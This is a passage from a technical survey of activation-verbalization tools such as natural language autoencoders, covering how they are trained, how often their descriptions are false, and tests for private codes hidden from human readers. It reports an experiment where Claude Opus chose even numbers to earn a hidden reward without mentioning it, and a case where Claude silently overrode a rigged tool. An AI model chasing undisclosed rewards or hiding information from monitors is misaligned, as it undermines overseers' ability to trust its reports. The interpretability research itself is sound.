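The check is only as good as the descriptions of the concepts, which come from the same kind of automatic method as descriptions of neurons. In one example, the decoder had to determine that a user was male, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder also receives the strength of each concept, which a list of descriptions leaves out. It may also draw its own conclusions from the concepts, and an auditor who can see which concepts it received can't see how it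 reached its answer.

### Recovered text for another model to read

In AVPO, the two-step method from *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the channel is a piece of English text that Qwen3-32B reads. The inverter reconstructs that text from the last token's activation and never receives the question.

The inverter first learns to copy the original text. In a second stage, it writes eight reconstructions for each activation, and training favours those with a high score over those with a low one:

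score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × match in names and numbers

The gist and detail scores measure how well Qwen3-32B can answer questions from the reconstruction. The table shows the share of available marks each module earned on new texts after training on the same collection.

| Module | Reading Llama-3.1-8B | Reading Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle, copy of the studied model | 0.423 | 0.496 |
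| LatentQA, copy of the studied model | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| AVPO, copy of the studied model | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| AVPO, Qwen3-4B | 0.624 | 0.638 |

A 4-billion-parameter inverter did better than a copy of the 24-billion-parameter model it was reading. But Qwen3-32B both supplied the reward in training and graded the final test, so part of AVPO's lead may come from learning to produce outputs that Qwen3-32B scores highly.

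Results from other graders are more mixed. On summaries of patient notes, question-answering verbalizers invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases, while AVPO did so in 10%. Both rarely recovered the right name (3% for AVPO, 1–9% for the others). AVPO got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, no better than answering without any text, while the others were nearly always right. AVPO had scored 96% before the second stage of training, which also made the reconstructions more repetitive.

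The written reconstruction helps an auditor locate a mistake. Suppose the original text names the host of an award ceremony, the reconstruction mentions only a ceremony, and the final answer names the wrong host. The answering model must have invented the name. If the wrong name is already in the reconstruction, the error arose earlier, though the activation may still have contained the right name and the inverter may have missed it.

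AVPO's answers are about the input, so even a perfect reconstruction of a prompt given to a secret-keeping model would not contain the secret word.

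## Natural language autoencoders and their developers' own tests

AVPO trains its inverter to recover the text that the studied model read. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also turns an activation into English, but its main training uses no reference text. Instead, a description scores well if another model can rebuild the activation from it. Researchers can therefore train an NLA without knowing what any activation contains, and its descriptions can include things that are not in the prompt.

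Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. An explanation can meet this definition and still be false, and most of the developers' tests relate in some way to whether the explanations are true.

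### The round trip

The method uses three copies of one language model. One is the model being studied, which stays fixed. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

1. The studied model reads a text, and the researchers take its activation at one layer and one token. They rescale the activation to a length of 1, so only its direction matters.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes four or five short snippets, less than 500 tokens in all.
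3. The reconstructor receives the snippets and nothing else from the studied model. It has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned linear map with a constant added turns its final activation into a guess at the original.

For the Claude NLAs in the main tests, that layer is two thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer has all of the model's layers and the reconstructor has the first two thirds, so together they have about five thirds as many layers as the model they explain. The NLA is therefore no simpler than that model, except that the verbalizer can pass only a few hundred words of text to the reconstructor.

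Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it is a copy of a model that has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty and the formal chronicle style. The verbalizer was trained to produce such lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor was trained to produce the activation from the list.

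Claude wrote these lists from the text alone, so they are guesses about what another model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Outside researchers have since tested how much the guesses matter by varying them, for example in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

### Reconstruction as a reward

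After the warm start, both parts train together to reduce the reconstruction error. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the error is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This number is hard to interpret alone, so the developers compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.80 and the NLA gives 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. The formula compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

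The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it samples its words, and the error can't be backpropagated through sampling. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to lower error more likely. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, training makes text like the first two more likely and text like the third less likely, even if all three descriptions are false.

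In practice the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, minus a penalty for drifting from the style of the warm start. The penalty helps keep the text fluent. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose, so good reconstruction doesn't require a readable explanation.

The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished Claude NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

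### Five tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more informative. They used five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, including classifying the text, picking its true continuation and inferring traits of the user, such as occupation. Scores rose during training on all five tasks for all three Claude models. Lek and colleagues report that the Claude NLAs scored about 78–86% on classification and 93–98% on choosing the continuation.

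Some of the gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 scored 83% after the warm start and 86% after further training. The same NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. This comparison is hard to interpret because the studied models differ, but it does give a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

The developers also note that a language model given the full transcript would probably do well on every task. The tasks can therefore show that an NLA improves during training, but not that it adds information beyond the transcript. Denamganaï makes the same point about questions that the input already answers.

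Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLA training teaches a general skill in reading activations. They took verbalizers from four points in the training for Opus 4.6 and taught them to answer questions, using the LatentQA data. All four did better than a plain copy of Opus with the same question training. But longer NLA training did not steadily improve the results, and the warm-start version sometimes beat later ones. Training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation took less compute and was often as good a preparation.

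### Looking for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which word order or phrasing carries information that no human reader would notice. To check for this, the developers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training.

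This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against one that depends on content. If the verbalizer's mention of a king encoded something unrelated to kings, a French translation would still mention the king.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictions from the descriptions, and the other condensed them to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both rewrites remove information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the drop after removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor was partly using false statements.

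The developers also compared the descriptions with sparse autoencoder features active on the same text, and generally found strong agreement. The comparison is loose because NLA claims are often more specific than the broad concepts features capture. A feature for historical writing would support the claim that a text is about a dynasty, but not the name of the ruler. The descriptions' writing quality declined steadily during training, since the penalty for drift is the only part of the reward that favours good prose.

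### True themes and false details

NLAs often make false claims about the text that the studied model has read. For the rabbit couplet, the NLA's description quoted a line about "my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from its descriptions and judge each one against the source. Haiku's judgments were generally reliable but sometimes wrong.

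The text supported claims about its theme, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", more often than claims about specific details, such as a person's name or a supposed quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text. For the passage on Korean history, the NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that suited the subject but did not appear in the passage.

The reward may explain why such mistakes persist. Suppose a text discusses Joseon records without naming a king. A description that names a Joseon king is false, but it points the reconstructor towards Korean history and may bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original than naming no king would. Naming a French king would be equally false but probably less helpful.

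The developers found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true, one of which is repetition. They ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were true more often. That makes sense if the details the verbalizer invents differ each time. But neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a mistake it is prone to could also recur. Li and colleagues' verbalizer, for example, kept naming the country that a person's name suggested.

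The other sign is how much the reconstruction error rises when someone deletes the claim. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy, and the developers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text rather than to whether it is true. If it responded to truth, deleting a related falsehood should raise the error no more than deleting an unrelated one. On their account, deleting true claims raises the error most because those claims tend to be the closest to the text.

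If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should reduce the share of claims that are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this share stayed roughly flat during training, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on open models, it rose along with the FVE.

All these results concern claims about the input. The developers don't know whether claims about what a model "suspects" are false at the same rate, or whether repetition and deletion help identify the true ones.

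### Editing the explanation

For claims about what a model is doing, the developers' most direct test is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The edit that turned Claude's rabbit into a mouse was one such test, and it worked about half the time. The developers also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. If Δ is the activation rebuilt from the edited version minus the one rebuilt from the original, they changed Claude's activation at the end of the first line to

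h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. From a strength of 0.5 upwards, Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing Claude's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The plan in Opus may lie mostly at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too rough.

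Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it might have made Claude more likely to write "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's text at the end of that line described even numbers as rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in this text, averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions and added it at that one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and its answers were always numbers. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the behaviour did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

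The developers conclude that the explanation captured a belief that Opus held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty. On this reading, the experiment shows only that something at that token affects the choice. It could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, any of which could respond to the vector in the same way.

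The edits also test the reconstructor as much as the verbalizer. A reconstructor good at turning words into activations might make Claude plan to end the line with "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to say "rabbit". One control would be to add "mouse" to a description that never mentioned an animal. If Claude then ended the line with "mouse" just as often, the steering would be weak evidence that the original description was right.

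### The limits the developers state

Anthropic says in its announcement that the most important limitation is that "NLA explanations can be wrong". A reader can catch invented details by checking the transcript, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that "NLAs are blackboxes by construction", so nobody can trace a sentence to the part of the activation that produced it. They also warn that the verbalizer may make its own inferences.

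The developers also worry that the training objective could in principle lead the verbalizer to copy the input, or to write text that only the reconstructor can use. Current NLAs sometimes quote the input word for word, but they can't copy all of it because the training texts are longer than the 500-token limit. The developers have not found either problem serious so far, but write that "it is unclear whether these pathologies will remain benign". Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger even where other methods can detect it.

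The computation an NLA requires limits how much it can cover. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. A finished NLA writes several hundred tokens for every activation, so applying it to a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to examine and may miss an important one.

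The developers therefore recommend reading NLA output for themes rather than for single claims, and confirming any finding by another method.

### Complexity or testability

In 2026 the method prompted a dispute about how far to trust such modules. One side holds that trust in a tool should fall as its complexity rises. A probe that outputs one number can be wrong, but its output can't include made-up details such as a king or a motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that probes and sparse autoencoders presumably have less capacity to hallucinate. When a complex module goes wrong, its users may be unable to find out why. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that NLAs could fail both as science and as safety tools, because nobody can trace their claims to parts of the activation and because they may describe the thoughts a monitor is looking for when those thoughts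 aren't there.

People who prefer simple tools can accept that testing matters more than complexity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very complex, but biologists trust it because they have compared its predictions with measured structures. No comparable measurements exist for a model's suspicions or hidden aims. These people argue that when nobody can check a tool's answers, its complexity is the best available guide to how often it might be wrong. Their preference applies where simple tools are good enough, and they can still use NLAs as a source of ideas.

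The other side holds that researchers should judge each claim separately, because one tool can produce some claims that they can test and others that they can't. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to use a calculating tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers could test this claim even though the NLA is opaque. They traced which features had contributed to the output, and found that features for "ends in 91" were active before Claude called the tool and outweighed the tool's result.

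The NLA's output suggested that Claude took an English-speaking user for a Russian. This also led researchers to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They checked and found such examples. Simple tools need the same scrutiny, as Devbunova's layout-detecting probe showed.

Šekrst and Geld argue for testing each claim, and write that the opacity of NLAs is not what worries them. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what it does. Suppose that, according to a description, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to find the right activation. Someone could then replace the motive with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class,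 and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

A related method that Chalnev developed independently gives some support to this distinction. Denamganaï reports that its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better, which counts in favor of the other side of the dispute.

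Šekrst and Geld's example of a proper test is an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before Claude answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, replacing it should not have changed that answer.

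For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the explanatory part of a description and rebuilding the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part, and readers should treat it as unverified. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This would screen out many empty claims with little effort. It wouldn't settle all the others, because their objection to the reward experiment applies to any steering done this way.

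Both sides would trust a complex tool that had passed good tests, and would use an untested NLA description only as a hypothesis. They disagree about claims that nobody yet knows how to test. Suppose a linear probe and an NLA both indicate that Claude believed the blackmail scene was a test. One side says an auditor should give the probe more weight because the probe's simplicity leaves less room for fabrication. The other would trust neither result, since the probe may have learned to detect melodramatic writing instead.

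An auditor who adjusts trust for complexity can still give an untested reading a little weight in a release decision. Šekrst and Geld would instead keep a claim about a model's motives out of the audit's record until it had passed an intervention test, though they acknowledge that such a test may not exist for hidden aims and deception in a real model.

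## Independent audits of the reconstruction score

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for four open models. In the second half of 2026, outside researchers used them to test whether a high reconstruction score is evidence that a description is true, mostly by checking what the descriptions claimed about the input.

### Good scores from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested this by altering the warm start, in which an NLA learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what the studied model is processing. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one on ordinary guesses and the other on guesses they had asked Claude to make false. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

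After the warm start, the NLA trained on false guesses had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap, and Denamganaï reports final scores of 0.68 and 0.70. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the claims plausible for the NLA with the false start, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. (Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text or the world, not merely convincing.) So almost all of the claims could be implausible with hardly any loss of score. In the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning, while reconstruction improved.

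The false descriptions contained some truth, since Claude kept quoting the last word of each text correctly even when told to get everything wrong. The end of the text contributes a great deal to reconstruction. Another NLA, trained only on Claude's paragraphs about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn to use. For example, if Claude regularly gives Latin American crafts a Portuguese origin, "Portuguese" is a clue to the real subject.

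NLAs for larger models may make fewer mistakes. Anthropic judged 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme to be true, compared with 28% of its claims about named people, places and things and 24% of its claims about other details. This NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA.

Lek and colleagues found high rates of false claims in all four NLAs that Anthropic released. They had another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compare each claim with the source text and mark it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. They left out claims about upcoming text or hidden computation.

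| Released NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly from the description (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of the description taken up by such claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The two larger models do better than the two smaller ones, but four models from three families are too few to establish a trend.

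Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B to track the errors over training. They combined the share of false or unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into one index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

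The descriptions became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a reader model a question that the two texts answer differently. They compared the probability it gave the right answer when given the right description and when given the description of the other text. The logarithm of the ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 at the end of the warm start to 1.2–2.4, mostly because the wrong description lowered the probability of the right answer more than before. The right description's advantage over no description also grew, but only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49.

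### Changing one claim at a time

Counting false claims doesn't show which claims the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto measured this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* by changing one claim in a description, such as a date, and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. The score is

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The floor is the average similarity between a rebuilt activation and the wrong original, so r̃ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers r̃ by more than a set threshold.

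On ordinary web text, the released Qwen NLA had an r̃ of 0.84. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims and found that 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. For nearly all the claims, a different version would have scored about as well.

The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to content that is in the activation. Dingeto's method recovered a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation definitely encoded it. If the test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but this correction is rough because a topic is easier to encode than a detail. Careless editing can also inflate the figure. Dingeto's first editing model often changed more than the target claim, which raised apparent grounding about sevenfold. The final test used a model that changed only the target claim in 99.3%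 of cases.

Many of the details may be missing from the activation. Linear probes at single positions recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for guessing, and the general subject about 18% of the time. When Dingeto altered whole descriptions, paraphrases kept 89% of the original score, while descriptions with their content words masked kept 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of a description.

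The gist of a description is hard to separate from its details. The forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, from July 2026, describes an experiment that replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once. In one example, Bing Maps became Stripe and Redmond became Austin. For an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B with an FVE of 0.41, this lowered the FVE by 0.219. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of the original specifics were already false, so false names can still convey the gist. A description with several related names probably loses little when one of them changes, because the others still indicate the same subject.

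### Identification and discrimination

An auditor has to tell apart true and false descriptions of an activation, but NLA training never includes false descriptions to reject. Denamganaï therefore distinguishes identification, which means picking out the activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, which means separating true from false descriptions of a single activation.

Denamganaï tested both abilities on the released Qwen NLA with 40 real conversations between users and a chatbot, using the NLA's own reconstructor R in place of a human auditor. R turned each candidate account c into an activation, and the account's score was cos(R(c), h), the cosine similarity between that activation and the real one, h. Unlike a person, R trained alongside the verbalizer and produces output that can be compared directly with h. If R can't separate true from false accounts, a person with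 only the description is unlikely to do better.

Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's description of each conversation as the true account and compared its score with the scores of descriptions of eight other conversations. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another Qwen model write altered versions with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept those that a language-model judge confirmed had changed the meaning. The true account beat these versions only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 35 conversations had usable altered versions, and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is consistent with chance.

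The reconstructor picked the right activation from 40 candidates almost as often when given a rival description (94.9%) as when given the original (95.0%).

The geometry accounts for this. The reconstruction starts out about 22° away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to that error. If the angle were exactly 90°, the new error would be given by

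cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which works out at 22.06°, an increase of 0.06°. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for rivals with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78°, and the account of a different conversation added 23.86°. Rewording a description therefore disturbed the reconstruction about 30 times as much as falsifying one of its claims.

The experiment's weakness is that it assumes the verbalizer's description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of this NLA's claims about other texts were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" only replaces one false claim with another, and even a reconstructor that tracked truth could not be expected to do better with either. The 60.2% figure may therefore understate how well the NLA distinguishes true claims from false ones. A stricter version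 would use only descriptions that someone had checked, claim by claim, against the conversation.

Šekrst and Geld argue that an entirely true description can identify an activation without explaining it. In the experiment where a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. Only the first description helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Even a score that rewarded truth would therefore not be enough to select good explanations.

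None of the four audits tested claims about what an activation does in the model. Šekrst and Geld propose that developers publish the rate of false claims about the input next to the FVE, and that readers treat that rate as a lower bound on the error rate for claims nobody can check. That is prudent, but the two rates needn't be related. Denamganaï points out that a model might encode an intention more distinctly than the details of its input, so an NLA could make fewer errors about intentions than about the input.

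### Private codes

False words might also help reconstruction because they belong to the kind of private code Anthropic looked for. Dingeto built a synthetic setting to detect such codes.

Dingeto trained small networks from scratch on stories made from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the first three blanks and before the last two, so it could not contain the activity or the ending, and the truth of every claim was known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her as being at the market with a mirror and going on to paint, and the description still scored 0.94. Changing the true word "Mia" lowered the score by 0.01, while changing any of the false words "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. A reader cannot rule out that the NLA's two models use "mirror"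 to mean a compass.

To find out whether such words were private to the pair, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never received the pair's descriptions and repeated the test with it. In the blanks where false words had mattered, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. A reconstructor that was simply worse would have lost the true claims too, so the false words must have had a meaning specific to the original pair. Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs.

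The audits of released NLAs found little sign of a private language. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions, and the median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. About one rewrite in twenty moved it by over 25%, although the judge considered the meaning unchanged. Paraphrasing also had little effect on the reconstruction in Anthropic's own tests and in Dingeto's test of the Qwen NLA.

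These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because paraphrasing a description, as Anthropic did with its French translations, can miss a code that depends on content. If "market" stands for a forest, "bazaar" might work just as well. Replacing the reconstructor can expose such a code. Codes are also easier to form in the synthetic setting, because every description has to name an activity and an ending that the activation can't contain, and those words come from short lists, so they can be used to encode something else. An NLA that writes ordinary English can usually add a word instead of misusing one.

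Two further results fall between these extremes. Anurin gave descriptions from one open model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. According to Denamganaï, the descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by as much as undoing 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning would have worsened it. Part of that gain may therefore have worked only between the original verbalizer and reconstructor, though the two models' activations also encode different things. Dingeto trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and found that 48% of the words it stated were grounded but only 6% were true. The false words could have served as a code, but Dingeto measured grounding in this experiment with the pair's own reconstructor, so they may only have conveyed the gist.

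### What the average leaves out

Lek and colleagues identified a limit of the reconstruction score that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Let H be the activation and u the reconstructor's guess, both rescaled to length 1. The squared error is

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2H·u = 2 − 2H·u

The verbalizer may write the same description z for many different activations. Let μ(z) be their average, called the conditional mean. Averaged over these activations, the loss is

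2 − 2μ(z)·u

The reconstructor can only choose the direction of u. The best choice is the direction of μ(z), which makes μ(z)·u equal to the length of μ(z), so

best achievable loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The mean is the only property of the activations fitting a description that affects the reward. Two descriptions with the same conditional mean get the same reward, even if one rules out far more possibilities.

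Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without a description, the mean is (0, 0) and the best loss is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the best loss is still 2. The description "right or up" also rules out two directions, but the remaining two average to (0.5, 0.5), which has length about 0.71, so the best loss falls to 0.59. Both descriptions are true and halve the possibilities, but training would reward only "right or up".

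Lek and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asking it to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, but noise has moved the copy to (0.55, 0.5), about midway between right and up. With a typical noise of 0.6 in each coordinate, the best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008. The description therefore receives a reward, although it was worthless under the old score.

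### Rewards that favour truth

Flow-NLA, which Lek and colleagues built on this idea, rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help remove noise across a wide range of noise levels. The range matters because when there is almost no noise, the activation can be recovered from the copy regardless of the description, and when there is only noise, the reward again depends only on the conditional mean.

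| Studied model | False or unsupported claims, standard NLA (%) | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (%) | Questions answered correctly, standard NLA (%) | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA's rate of bad claims was 8 to 17 percentage points lower, and it was about equally informative on these questions, but most of its claims were still bad. The rate mostly stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method did more to prevent the usual deterioration than to improve accuracy. It isn't clear why the method works. The new reward, like the old one, compares activations and doesn't check any claim against the text, and the argument about conditional means doesn't imply fewer falsehoods. Lek and colleagues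 add that other differences between the training runs limit what they can attribute to the reward.

A more direct remedy is to reward claims that match the text. The experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B added a reward term for the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42, so the false details were not needed for that level of reconstruction. Language models comparing descriptions preferred the new version 83.6% of the time. But the reward depends only on matching strings. If a text mentions Jake and the number 17, a description in which Jake is 17 years old earns the full reward even if 17 is a house number.

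In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on checkable claims rose substantially, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. They also found that some scores on auditing tasks fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving.

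Both rewards depend on the source text, so neither can correct a false claim about the model's reasoning. Lek and colleagues chose not to use the text because a verbalizer trained to agree with it may learn to describe the text's contents at the expense of what can be learned only from the activation.

### Training the studied model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the studied model and leaves the NLA's training alone. While the model learns to predict text, small linear predictors read one of its layers and try to recover content that the researchers have chosen in advance, such as which of 64 common words occurred recently. The model trains on both goals at once:

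loss = text-prediction loss + w × loss of the linear predictors

where w sets the weight of the second goal. To keep the loss low, the model has to hold the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. Because the predictors train along with the model, they don't go out of date as its activations change, but Dingeto tests the result with new probes in case the model has adapted to the original predictors.

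In the synthetic stories, new probes decoded the chosen content perfectly. NLAs trained on these models described it correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. On Pythia-160M, the improvement was large but incomplete. New probes detected the 64 words with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 on an ordinary copy, and any loss in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. Of the NLA's statements that a word had occurred, 44% were correct, compared with 6% for the NLA on the ordinary copy.

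Since the probe is more reliable than the NLA, an auditor can use it to check the NLA's descriptions. Dingeto tested this against an adversary that replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the one that lowers the reconstruction score least. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the adversary's choice lowered it by only 0.022, so the score was almost useless for catching these false words. The probe still separated true words from false ones on the RECAP model, with an AUROC of 0.95, but did no better than guessing on the ordinary copy, with an AUROC of 0.51.

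RECAP protects only the chosen words. For the next 64 most common words, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary copy. The protection also weakens if training continues without the predictors. After 250 such steps, the AUROC for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84, though using the predictors on every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. Only someone who trains the model can apply RECAP, so it doesn't help an outside auditor who has only the finished model.

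Pythia-160M is also tiny by current standards, while the other remedies have been tried on models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Choosing what to protect may be harder in a larger model. Researchers can list 64 common words, but a probe for "the model suspects a test" would need labelled examples of that suspicion. Even then, the probe would show only that the model stores the information. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed.

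## Module readings as evidence in audits of frontier models

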